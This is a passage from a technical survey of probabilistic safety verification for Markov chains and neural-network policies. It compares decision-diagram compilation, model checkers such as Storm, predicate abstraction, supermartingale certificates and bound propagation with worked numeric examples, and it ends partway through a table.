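Other tests had mixed results. In Herman's protocol, a ring of processes flips coins until exactly one process holds a token. Storm's explicit engine was slow to build the model but then handled additional steps very efficiently, so Rubicon had an advantage only over short horizons. In a model with eight queues, Rubicon was faster than the explicit engine only up to about ten steps.

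Rubicon did worst on some standard benchmarks. One models a protocol that sends a file in packets and resends lost ones. With 16 packets, Rubicon took 0.48 seconds for a horizon of 10 steps and 13.89 seconds for 40 steps. Storm's explicit engine took less than 0.1 seconds in both cases. Rubicon's final diagram for 40 steps had only 146 nodes, so nearly all the time must have gone into building it.

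Reusing a diagram with new probabilities is one of Rubicon's strengths. For 15 factories and 15 days, it took about 40 seconds to compile a diagram and less than a tenth of that to evaluate it for a new set of probabilities. Storm could not produce a comparable formula for the answer within 30 minutes. This comparison used a 2021 version of Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents features added since then.

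Rubicon can't represent choices without probabilities, such as the behavior of another driver. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) adds such choices to Dice. It compiles choices with and without probabilities into decision diagrams, converts the result into a small Markov decision process, and uses Storm to compute the worst case. In the paper's example, a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway at a speed that may change at every step. After three imprecise sensor readings suggest that the vehicle has crossed, the probability that it is still on the runway is at most 3.6%, whatever its speed was at each step. Like Rubicon's translation, the method works only for a fixed number of steps.

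### Why loops need division

Salmani and Derkinderen connect the two methods by turning a Markov chain into an arithmetic circuit, which is a d-DNNF with AND replaced by multiplication and OR by addition. Each state becomes an addition gate, and each transition becomes a gate that multiplies the transition's probability by the value of the next state. Evaluating the circuit is the same calculation as solving the chain's equations backwards from the last states.

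They also map circuits to chains, provided the circuit's weights behave like probabilities. A circuit can multiply the results of two independent parts directly, but a chain is in only one state at a time, so the mapping places the parts one after the other. For example, to compute the probability that it is cloudy and there is an earthquake, the mapping builds a chain that branches first on whether it is cloudy and then on whether there is an earthquake.

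The first mapping requires a chain without cycles, apart from states that the chain never leaves. The trip on the open road violates this condition, because x depends on y and y depends on x. A circuit gate cannot be its own input, even indirectly. The obstacle is algebraic as well. If v is the probability of failing to brake and e the probability that the trip ends, then

x = (1 − e)v² / (e + (1 − e)v²).

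A weighted count only adds and multiplies weights, so it is always a polynomial in those weights. This expression needs a division, so if the weights are built from v and e by addition and multiplication, no formula has a weighted count that equals it for all values of v and e. Compilation alone is therefore not enough for unbounded horizons.

Unrolling still gives sound bounds. The probability of a crash within h steps is a lower bound on the probability of ever crashing. For an upper bound, Holtzen and colleagues subtract from 1 the probability of reaching, within h steps, a state from which a crash is impossible. Unrolling the trip for 50 visits to the open road puts x between 0.0793 and 0.0825. The gap is the probability that the trip is still going, so it shrinks slowly if trips are long.

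Another option is to combine the methods. A compiled circuit can compute the one-step probability v = 0.098, even for a rule with many sensors, and the equations for the loop then have only two unknowns. This works if the sensor readings are independent from one decision to the next. If broken sensors stay broken, the states must also record which sensors work, and the number of states grows quickly.

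Salmani and Derkinderen suggest extending their mapping to unrolled cyclic chains but leave this to future research. They also cite earlier experiments on cycle-free Bayesian networks in which weighted model counting was much faster than model checking for some very large models.

### Diagrams inside model checkers

PRISM and Storm also use decision diagrams, but their algebraic decision diagrams (ADDs) can have any number at the leaves instead of just 0 and 1. One diagram represents the transition matrix. It tests the bits of the current and next states, and each leaf gives the probability of a transition. Another diagram represents the list of risks, with one number per state. The model checker multiplies the two diagrams once for every step.

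An ADD needs a separate leaf for each different number. Suppose a state records which of the vehicle's three sensors fire. The eight possible patterns have different probabilities, from 0.006 to 0.504, so the ADD for the matrix needs at least eight leaves. With 100 sensors that all differ in reliability, it could need 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. A compiled BDD avoids this because it stores the probabilities as weights on individual variables, two per sensor. For ten factories, the ADD for the matrix has 1.9 million nodes.

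ADDs work well when a model is symmetric. If the 100 sensors were equally reliable, the probability of a pattern would depend only on how many sensors fire, which leaves at most 101 different values. In Herman's protocol, Storm's ADD engine benefited because all processes used the same coin. When Holtzen and colleagues gave each process a different bias, the ADD engine ran out of memory with 17 processes, while Rubicon and the explicit engine were unaffected. In the model with queues, the matrix had a small diagram, but the list of risks contained so many different values that the ADD engine soon failed.

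Model checkers therefore offer several engines. According to *A storm is Coming* (2017), Storm's explicit matrices are faster for small and medium-sized models, ADDs can represent very large ones, and a hybrid engine uses each where it works better. Before the calculation, Storm can also merge states that behave alike. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* notes that the merged model is often small enough for an explicit matrix.

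### Programs with unbounded values

ADDs and compiled BDDs both need a finite number of states. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for programs with arrays and unbounded integers. The nodes of its diagrams test conditions such as A[0] > 0, and the leaves hold expressions such as x/2.

One of their examples is a program that goes through an array of N numbers. For each positive entry, it flips a fair coin and sets x to 0 if the coin lands heads. The expected final value of x is its initial value divided by 2ᵏ, where k is the number of positive entries. Listing all the cases takes a formula for each of the 2ᴺ patterns of positive entries, but the diagram only has to count the positive entries, as in the 100-sensor rule. For N = 100, that takes 5,050 decision nodes.

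Some paths combine contradictory conditions, as in predicate decision diagrams. A solver for arithmetic and logic finds and removes these paths. In one program, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

The method has two rules for loops. The first unrolls the loop until the result stops changing, which gives an exact answer. This never happens for the trip, because every further visit to the open road adds a little to the crash probability. The second rule, induction, starts from a proposed upper bound and checks that another round of the calculation does not exceed it. For the trip, substituting the proposed bounds x ≤ 0.09 and y ≤ 0.18 into the right-hand sides of the two equations gives about 0.089 and 0.179. Neither exceeds its bound, so the crash probability is at most 0.09 for trips of any length. Basgöze and colleagues use a stronger version of induction that can use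 several rounds of the calculation instead of one.

Their program, DDSolve, verified a network protocol with 25 participants, while Caesar, an earlier tool for such programs, managed only 5. On two of three families of finite models, DDSolve was also clearly faster than Storm's ADD engine when both used enough processor threads. Its main weakness is removing impossible paths. A few of the checks for such paths often take up most of the running time, especially when the program being verified multiplies variables. On one array program, DDSolve could not simplify the diagram and did worse than Caesar.

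## What can be proved when a neural network chooses every action?

Compiling a trained network alone gives only the probability that it makes a bad decision on one input drawn from a given distribution. Over many steps, the network changes that distribution, because each action affects what the agent observes next. For example, a vehicle that tends to brake late will take more of its readings close to obstacles than one that brakes early. Marzari and colleagues add that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate a safety property because errors build up. Finding the risk therefore requires analyzing the network and the environment together, to determine what the network does in every state it can bring about.

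### What a joint compilation would require

In principle, a single formula can describe both. For a horizon of h steps and a fixed start state, it would be

Start(s₀) ∧ ⋀ₜ [Net(sₜ, aₜ) ∧ Env(sₜ, aₜ, cₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ∧ (Unsafe(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Unsafe(sₕ)),

where t runs from 0 to h − 1. The variables sₜ are the bits of the state at step t, aₜ the bits of the action, and cₜ the coins that decide the environment's random outcomes. Net is the formula for the network, which for a binarized network consists of cardinality constraints. The coins have their probabilities as weights, and every other literal has the weight 1. Since the coins determine all states, actions and neuron outputs, each outcome of the coins corresponds to at most one model. The weighted count is therefore the probability of a violation within h steps.

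This formula contains h copies of the network, because the network receives a different state at each step. With 100 neurons and 20 steps, the copies add 2,000 variables. A compiler could instead turn the network into a BDD once and reuse it at every step, but that BDD would have to cover every input the policy might receive. BDD4BNN failed to do this for a network with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons.

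The finished diagram could still be small. After the compiler removes the other variables, only the coins remain, and the size bound of Holtzen and colleagues applies whatever the network computes. But their method did best when parts of the environment developed independently, like the factories with their separate strikes. A network that reads every state variable before each action is likely to make those parts depend on each other.

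Two searches of arXiv, a large archive of research papers, found no system that compiles a trained network and a stochastic environment together. One may exist elsewhere or under another description, but the survey by Marzari and colleagues lists none either. The closest work supplies separate pieces:

- Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, trained binarized policies for Atari games. They verified the policies' robustness, not the risk over time.
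- *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) encodes an agent's decisions and the environment's random outcomes as bits in one BDD, but without a trained policy network.
- *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) uses a binarized network to model the environment instead of the policy. A solver then searches for a good plan, without computing the probability of a violation.

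### Querying the network state by state

The simplest alternative is to leave the network as it is, query it state by state to build the induced Markov chain, and pass the chain to a model checker. The result is exact for the given environment model. A larger network makes each query slower but does not make the chain harder to analyze.

The number of states limits this method. The table shows two of the environments that Gross and Spieker tested. In each, the policy either always took its most probable action or sampled actions according to its probabilities.

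| Environment | Choice of action | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | most probable | 8,192 | 32,768 | 146 s |
| Crazy Climber | sampled | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1,313 s |
| Two moving obstacles | most probable | 625 | 8,698 | 1.5 s |
| Two moving obstacles | sampled | 15,625 | 892,165 | 1,325 s |

When the policies sampled their actions, they reached every state in the environment. This is expected because softmax, the usual output layer, gives every action a positive probability. Such a policy can reach any state that any other policy can, so following its choices does not make the state space smaller.

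Without the network, Storm took only 0.4 seconds to build and check the full Crazy Climber environment, which has the same 40,960 states. Nearly all of the 22 minutes must therefore have gone into querying the network and assembling the chain. At that rate, about 31 states per second, a billion states would take about a year.

Slow queries matter even more when the policy is a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* reports that a small reasoning model took over four hours on a chain with 17 states and reached the five-hour limit on a stock-trading task. The largest chain in these tests had 691 states. The experiments fixed the random seed to make the same prompt always produce the same answer, so each result holds only for that seed.

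When the chain is small enough, exact answers are convenient for diagnosing and repairing a policy. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges from a shared budget, choosing among four actions for each bridge, from doing nothing to replacing it. Its violation probability over 20 years was 3.5%, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. The deterioration rates were artificial, so little can be inferred about real bridges from these figures. The same software can replace one action with another wherever the policy chooses it, then rebuild the chain and recompute the risk without retraining. In the experiment where editing broke a fuel-reserve requirement, Gross gave the language model the computed probability and some sample states, and after one more round of editing the requirement was met again.

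The method still requires discrete states and a policy without memory. Researchers have checked policies with memory by sampling instead.

### Merging states into cells

A proof can cover more states than anyone could visit if it treats many similar states as one. The result is then usually a bound, because each group gets the value of its worst case. For example, suppose one group contains all distances from 40 to 50 metres, and the network brakes for most of them but continues for the rest. If the risk is 0.02 after braking and 0.3 after continuing, the whole group gets the value 0.3. Splitting the group where the network's decision changes would lower the value to 0.02 for the distances where it brakes.

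*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The networks are loosely modeled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that rely on a large lookup table. A network can replace such a table using about a thousandth of the storage. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and four inputs: the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, and the time until they are horizontally close. There are nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb", and a separate network for each previous advisory.

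Katz and colleagues divide the input space into boxes called cells. For each cell c, a bound-propagation tool finds a set A(c) that contains every advisory the network could give anywhere in the cell. The risk R(c) is 1 if the cell overlaps the collision region. Otherwise it is

R(c) = max_{a ∈ A(c)} Σᵢ pᵢ · max_{c′ ∈ Cᵢ} R(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th random outcome after advisory a, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that this outcome can lead to. The first maximum assumes the worst advisory, and the second assumes the worst place to end up. Both can only raise the result, so R(c) is a sound upper bound for every state in the cell.

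These pessimistic assumptions add up over 40 one-second steps. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, the first division into cells gave a useless bound of 1. Katz and colleagues then split cells wherever the possible consequences differed too much.

| Where cells are split | Cells | Time | Bound on collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advisory changes | 0.34 million | 157 s | 1.0 |
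| Also where the risks of possible next cells differ by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the risks of possible advisories differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The network and the true risk are the same in every row, so the whole drop from 1.0 to 0.0268 comes from using smaller cells. Dividing the space evenly into cells of the smallest size would have taken 236 million cells.

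For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 after about ten days on nine processor cores. It covers every situation 40 seconds before the aircraft come horizontally close. The worst case is an odd one, with both aircraft descending steeply. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. In the slices of the state space that Katz and colleagues plotted, the bounds were not far above estimates from 1,000 simulated flights, so the real risk in this model is probably of a similar size. Pilots in the model accelerate against an active advisory 20% of the time, which is a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

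The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The method was feasible with four inputs, but Katz and colleagues do not expect it to work for a policy that takes images. The analysis was still useful early on, when it exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

### Policies that choose at random

When a policy samples its actions, the action probabilities can differ from state to state within a group. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each transition an interval of probabilities. They use an integer-programming solver to compute the lowest and highest score the network can assign to each action within the group. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For example, if one action's score lies between 1 and 2 and the other's between 0 and 1, the first action's probability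 ranges from 0.5, when both scores are 1, to e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, when the scores are 2 and 0.

If an interval is too wide, the program splits the group. It then computes the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The environments were deterministic, so all the randomness came from the policies. The policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

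Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the shape of the groups. In one test, the policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular groups but 0 with octagonal groups and the same settings, which proves that the policy never fails in those 20 steps. In a test with one car following another, upper bounds for the same policy ranged from 0.62, computed in 29 minutes, to 0.031, computed in 152 minutes. A high upper bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe.

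The horizons were short, at 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the car and 6 for balancing a pole. These were typically the longest horizons for which the computation finished within three hours.

### Predicate abstraction with refinement

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) goes further by removing the fixed horizon and computing lower bounds as well as upper ones. Its environments have integer variables, and some events have no known probability. The method assumes the worst about these events and about the start state, so it bounds the worst-case risk.

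The program groups states by predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. All states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. To find the transitions between abstract states, the program uses a solver to check, for example, whether a group contains a state where the network chooses a particular action and the possible outcomes fall into particular groups. These checks take a lot of computation because each one includes the network, and every neuron adds a case distinction.

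At first, the only predicate is the one that defines unsafe states. The program computes the highest risk in this coarse model and compares it with a chosen threshold. If the risk is no higher than the threshold, the policy is safe by that standard. Otherwise, the program collects the most probable unsafe paths until their total probability exceeds the threshold, and checks whether they could really occur. There are four ways in which such an apparent violation can turn out to be an artifact of merging states:

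1. A path is impossible in the environment, whatever the policy does.
2. A path is possible, but only with actions that the network would not choose.
3. Each path is possible, but no single start state allows enough of them.
4. Some start state allows enough of them, but not with the actions that the network chooses.

The third case arises only with probabilities. Suppose a group merges the start states x = 1 and x = 2. One unsafe path is possible only from x = 1 and another only from x = 2, each with probability 0.3. The coarse model may add these probabilities to get 0.6, although the risk from either start state is only 0.3. Adding the predicate x ≤ 1 separates the two states.

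After each such finding, the program adds predicates that rule out the mistake and tries again. It must finish, because there are finitely many states and each round separates at least two that had been merged. In the worst case, though, it could put every state in its own group. To get an interval instead of a yes or no, the program moves the threshold in steps of 0.05 until the lower and upper bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

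The tests covered 32 combinations of a planning task and a trained policy. In one task the policy stacks blocks that sometimes fall, and the outcome is unsafe if too many lie on the table. In the others it slides numbered tiles or drives a truck that may drop packages. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Of the 32 runs, 16 finished within the limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows some typical results.

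| Task | Neurons per layer | Interval for the worst-case risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | [0.25, 0.27] | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | [0.17, 0.19] | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | [0.27, 0.30] | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | [0.95, 1] | 31,376 s |
| Truck | 16 | [0.1, 1] | limit reached |

The first three rows cover the same task with different networks, and the widest took over 400 times as long as the narrowest. Width has much less effect when software queries the network from outside.

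Only six of the 16 finished runs produced an upper bound below 1. In the other ten, the interval was [0.95, 1] or [0.99, 1], which proves that the policy almost certainly fails in the worst case. Such failure can be much easier to prove than safety, because a few very probable paths are enough. Of the 16 unfinished runs, ten stopped at [0.1, 1], while five had narrowed the interval to a width of less than 0.3.

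All 32 policies had a worst-case risk of at least 10%, and the lowest upper bound in any run was 19%. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method can prove that a good policy has a risk as low as one in a thousand.

Checking apparent violations was often the slowest part. In eight runs, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths, and six of those runs did not finish. Some policies first discard any action unavailable in the current state. This filter makes learning easier, but only four of the 13 runs with it finished, compared with 12 of 19 without it.

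### What the comparison with model checkers shows

Vinzent and colleagues also gave the same problems to five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. These programs do not accept neural networks as input, so the team had to encode each network in the environment model as an automaton that computes the neurons' values step by step. Storm, PRISM and one other program do not allow real-valued variables, so the team had to round the values for those three, and any answer would have been exact only for the rounded network.

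The model checkers solved one of the 32 problems, a task with six blocks and 16 neurons per layer. Storm's explicit engine, which lists states individually, took 180 seconds on it, while predicate abstraction took less than 80 seconds. The engines of Storm and PRISM that use decision diagrams solved none of the problems.

This joint analysis of a network and its environment with decision diagrams failed, but that is only weak evidence against compilation. The networks had ordinary real-valued weights, so the diagrams had to represent arithmetic on many-digit numbers, whereas each neuron in a binarized network only counts matches. The engines also store probabilities inside their diagrams, while a compiled formula keeps them outside as weights. A fair test would compile binarized policies directly, as BDD4BNN does, and join them to the environment. BDD4BNN did so badly when all inputs were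 free that success is far from assured.

The comparison also left out querying the network state by state. Storm could list all the states of one task even while computing every neuron inside the model, so querying the network from outside might well solve that task faster. The querying software would first need to handle many start states and events without known probabilities.

### Certificates instead of lists of states

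Another kind of proof assigns a number V(s) to each state s and checks that the numbers satisfy a few inequalities. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not increase on average in any other state:

Σ P(s, s′) · V(s′) ≤ V(s), summed over all next states s′.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s₀ is then at most V(s₀). If we stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of V over all runs never rises above its starting value V(s₀). V is at least 1 on every run that has become unsafe, so this average is at least the probability of having become unsafe. A quantity that does not increase on average is called a supermartingale, so V is called a supermartingale certificate.

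The induction proof for the open-road trip was a certificate of this kind, with V = 0.09 on the open road, 0.18 after a first failure to brake, 1 after a crash and 0 after a safe end.

With continuous states, V has to be a formula or another neural network. In two 2023 papers, Zikelic and colleagues trained policies that come with certificates, for systems with random disturbances. The certificates guarantee that the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with at least a stated probability. According to Vinzent and colleagues, these systems must be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a small change in the state has only a limited effect.

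Later work extends the idea. Badings and colleagues, cited in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), use neural certificates to verify policies. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies certificates to environments whose transition probabilities depend on parameters. The exact inequalities a certificate must satisfy matter. In the title of a 2023 article cited in the parametric MDP paper, So, Clark and Fan state that the safety guarantees of a related type of certificate "do not hold".

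A certificate avoids listing states, but someone still has to prove that its inequalities hold throughout the region of interest. If V is a neural network, this is a network verification problem, so certificates, as Marzari and colleagues put it, shift the burden of verification without removing it. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates and controllers for continuous-time systems, using bounds on the network's outputs during training. The method scaled much better than earlier ones but reached its practical limit at about five state variables. A policy may also be safe even if the training procedure cannot find a certificate that proves it.

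## Can bound propagation give probabilities for ordinary networks?

Most trained policies have real-valued weights and take continuous readings. Bound propagation can handle such networks, but a compiler for binarized networks cannot. Katz and colleagues used bound propagation as one step in an analysis over time to find every advisory a network might give within a cell. For a single decision, it can bound the violation probability directly.

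### Passing a box through two neurons

Suppose a vehicle has an obstacle ahead and two sensors, whose readings x and y lie between 0 and 1. Its network has two hidden neurons of the most common kind, rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x − y), score = h₁ − h₂,

and the vehicle brakes if the score is at least 0.4.

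This network is small enough to solve by hand, which gives a known answer to check the bounds against. The score equals y + min(x, y), so the vehicle fails to brake whenever y is below 0.2, and also when y is between 0.2 and 0.4 and x is below 0.4 − y. If the readings are independent and uniformly distributed, these cases have probabilities 0.2 and 0.02, so the violation probability is 0.22.

Interval propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Over all possible readings, x + y lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The score must be between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, but the true minimum is 0. A score of −1 would need h₁ = 0, which requires x = 0, and h₂ = 1, which requires x = 1. The lower bound is loose because interval propagation ignores the fact that both neurons depend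 on the same inputs.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information by enclosing each neuron between linear functions of the inputs. Since x + y is never negative, h₁ is exactly x + y. The sum z = x − y can have either sign, so the graph of h₂ has a bend. If z ranges from l to u, the graph lies on or above 0 and on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, u(z − l)/(u − l). Here that line is (x − y + 1)/2. Subtracting these bounds from h₁ gives

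0.5x + 1.5y − 0.5 ≤ score ≤ x + y,

so the score is between −0.5 and 2. For deeper networks, the method repeats these steps layer by layer.

A neuron is stable on a box of inputs if its sum keeps the same sign throughout the box. A stable ReLU is linear on that box and adds no error. For example, both neurons are stable if x is between 0.5 and 1 and y is between 0 and 0.5. Linear bounds then give the exact score, 2y, which ranges from 0 to 1, while intervals alone give a range of −0.5 to 1.5. Neurons are more often stable on smaller boxes, so splitting a box tightens the bounds.

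### From bounds to probabilities

A box contains no violations if its lowest possible score is at least 0.4, and only violations if its highest possible score is below 0.4. Otherwise it is undecided. As in the 2026 method of Li and colleagues, the total probability of the boxes containing only violations is a lower bound on the violation probability, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives the upper bound.

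The table shows this for the two-neuron network. Each round cuts every undecided box into four, and the bounds are rounded outwards.

| Side of the smallest boxes | Boxes checked so far (linear bounds) | Violation probability, linear bounds | Violation probability, intervals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1/2 | 5 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| 1/4 | 13 | [0, 0.375] | [0, 0.5] |
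| 1/8 | 37 | [0.140, 0.297] | [0.140, 0.391] |
| 1/16 | 77 | [0.199, 0.274] | [0.148, 0.274] |
| 1/32 | 153 | [0.202, 0.240] | [0.176, 0.240] |
| 1/64 | 305 | [0.206, 0.226] | [0.206, 0.238] |

A designer who needs a violation probability below 25% can stop at boxes of side 1/32. But no number of rounds gives exactly 0.22, because part of the boundary between braking and not braking is the slanted line x + y = 0.4, and some boxes always lie across it.

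The linear functions can also bound the violation probability without any splitting. The score is at most x + y, so the vehicle certainly fails to brake when x + y < 0.4, which has probability 0.08. It certainly brakes when 0.5x + 1.5y − 0.5 is at least 0.4, a condition that fails with probability about 0.433. One pass therefore puts the violation probability between 0.08 and 0.434, whereas the box method starts from [0, 1]. However, the program has to find the probability of a region with a slanted edge, which is easy with two inputs but hard with many.

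### What "exact" means for continuous inputs

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete by building Boolean formulas out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values (0 or 1) of a clause's three literals, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. The negation of a variable x is 1 − x. Adding up the clauses gives a network whose output equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies the formula. For example, the three-clause formula φ for the vehicle with three sensors becomes a network that outputs 3 on the four unsafe patterns and less on the other four. Counting the inputs with output 3 therefore counts the models of φ.

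The exact counter works with any verifier that gives correct yes-or-no answers. For each box, it uses the verifier to check whether the box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If there is no unsafe input, the box adds nothing to the count. If there is no safe input, every point in the box counts. If the box contains both, the counter cuts it in half and repeats the two checks on each half.

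This process ends because the counter treats each input as a number with a fixed number of decimal places. Along the boundary, the process may have to continue down to single grid points. The result is exact for the grid but may differ slightly from the probability for continuous readings. In the two-neuron example, steps of 0.1 give 25 unsafe points out of 121, or 20.7%, and steps of 0.01 give 2,230 out of 10,201, or 21.9%. The continuous probability is 22%. The difference matters little here, but a coarse grid could miss a very small unsafe region.

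In the experiments by Marzari and colleagues, the counter finished only on networks with two inputs, which had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and took between 196 and 234 minutes each. It reached the 24-hour limit on networks with five and ten inputs, and on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft and a standard test for verifiers. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

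A later counter, ProVe_SLR, did produce exact counts for ACAS Xu networks. It checks many boxes in parallel using bound propagation.

### Splitting on inputs

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compute sound bounds that are available at any time, instead of an exact count. Their program keeps a list of undecided boxes, processes the most probable ones in batches with linear bound propagation, and halves those that remain undecided. It chooses which input to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bounds.

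The property tested on ACAS Xu applies when another aircraft is far away and much slower. It requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the highest score marks the worst advisory. According to Marzari and colleagues, 34 of the 45 networks violate this property. The table shows how quickly the bounds on the share of unsafe inputs tighten for three of them.

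| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact count by ProVe_SLR | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for the exact count | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The exact counts ran on more powerful hardware, so the difference in speed is probably larger than the measured times show. Within an hour, the bounds prove that network 4,3 violates the property on less than 2% of inputs. For network 4,9, where violations are rarest, the upper bound after an hour is still more than three times the lower bound.

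The program accepts any distribution for which it can compute the probability of a box. This includes independent inputs with standard distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks. It also handles correlated normal variables by adding a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent variables into correlated ones. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors, so the bounds are sound only up to those errors.

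The number of inputs is the main obstacle. In the two-neuron example, halving the sides of the boxes roughly halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided boxes, because the boundary is a line. With n inputs, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so halving the gap takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes. That is a factor of 16 for five inputs, and more than 10²³⁵ for an image with 784 pixels. Splitting only the inputs that matter most reduces the computation, but doesn't help much if they all matter.

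Boetius and colleagues measured this growth on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The task was to prove or disprove a fairness condition that compares the predictions for men and women. All input variables were discrete, so the network could also be run on every combination of values, which was faster than branch and bound for up to three variables. Branch and bound took less than 30 minutes with seven variables on a desktop computer without a graphics card, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which have 2.4 billion combinations of values.

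Network size mattered much less. For the version with four inputs, running times were similar for networks with ten neurons and with 10,000. But the larger networks were no more accurate than the smaller ones and may have learned equally simple boundaries, so this result might not carry over to policies that need a large network.

### Splitting on neurons

The two-neuron network has only one unstable neuron, h₂, so two cases suffice. If x ≥ y, the score is 2y, and this case contributes 0.18 to the violation probability. If x < y, the score is x + y, and this case contributes 0.04, for a total of exactly 0.22. Splitting once on h₂ gives the exact answer, while using 305 boxes leaves a gap of 0.02.

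*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to larger networks. The program repeatedly picks the case with the widest gap between its bounds, chooses an unstable neuron, and splits the case in two, one where the neuron's sum is negative and one where it is not. Once every neuron in a case is stable, the network is linear there and the gap is zero. A network with N unstable neurons can have up to 2ᴺ cases, so the program relies on linear bounds to answer the question much earlier.

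Wang and Tsiotras added a little normally distributed noise to an input and asked whether the network would still give an acceptable output with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the share of problems decided within two minutes and the average time. The last column shows the better of their program's two versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Splitting on inputs (Boetius and colleagues) | Splitting on neurons |
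|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 92%, 20 s | 100%, 9 s |
| Text classification | 30 | 42%, 74 s | 99.8%, 1 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19%, 98 s | 100%, 2 s |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 57 s |

Splitting on inputs works best on ACAS Xu but is nearly useless for images. On the handwritten digits, it decided 19% of the problems, the same as a single pass with linear bounds and no splitting. Splitting on neurons made a large difference on the digits but a smaller one on the photographs, where a single pass already decided 49%.

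The size of the network matters more when the program splits on neurons. In another test on handwritten digits, one version of the program decided every problem for a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, but 57% for one with ten layers of 1,024 neurons.

These results are estimates, not the sound bounds that the method gives in theory. Each case is a region cut out by slanted planes, and computing its probability exactly is slow when there are many inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated it from 100,000 random samples. In over 99.5% of the problems decided, the answer holds with more than 99.99% confidence, but not with certainty. The noise was also so small that most neurons probably kept the same sign throughout. Over a policy's full range of operating conditions, many more neurons would change sign.

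### Weighted model integration

Both kinds of splitting have to trade accuracy against ease of calculation. The probability of a box is easy to compute, but boxes fit a slanted boundary badly, and regions that follow the boundary are hard to integrate over. Weighted model integration uses regions that follow the boundary and computes the integrals exactly.

It extends weighted model counting to formulas that contain linear inequalities such as x + y < 0.4 as well as true-or-false variables. For a formula Δ and a weight function w,

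WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx,

where μ runs over the consistent ways of making each variable and inequality true or false so that Δ holds. Each μ describes a region with flat sides, and w plays the role of a probability density. If there are no continuous variables, the integrals disappear and the formula is an ordinary weighted model count.

To add fog to the two-neuron example, suppose it is foggy 10% of the time. In clear weather both readings are uniform, while in fog the second reading tends to be weaker, with density 2(1 − y). The violation formula then has four regions, one for each combination of weather and sign of x − y:

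| | x ≥ y | x < y |
|---|---|---|
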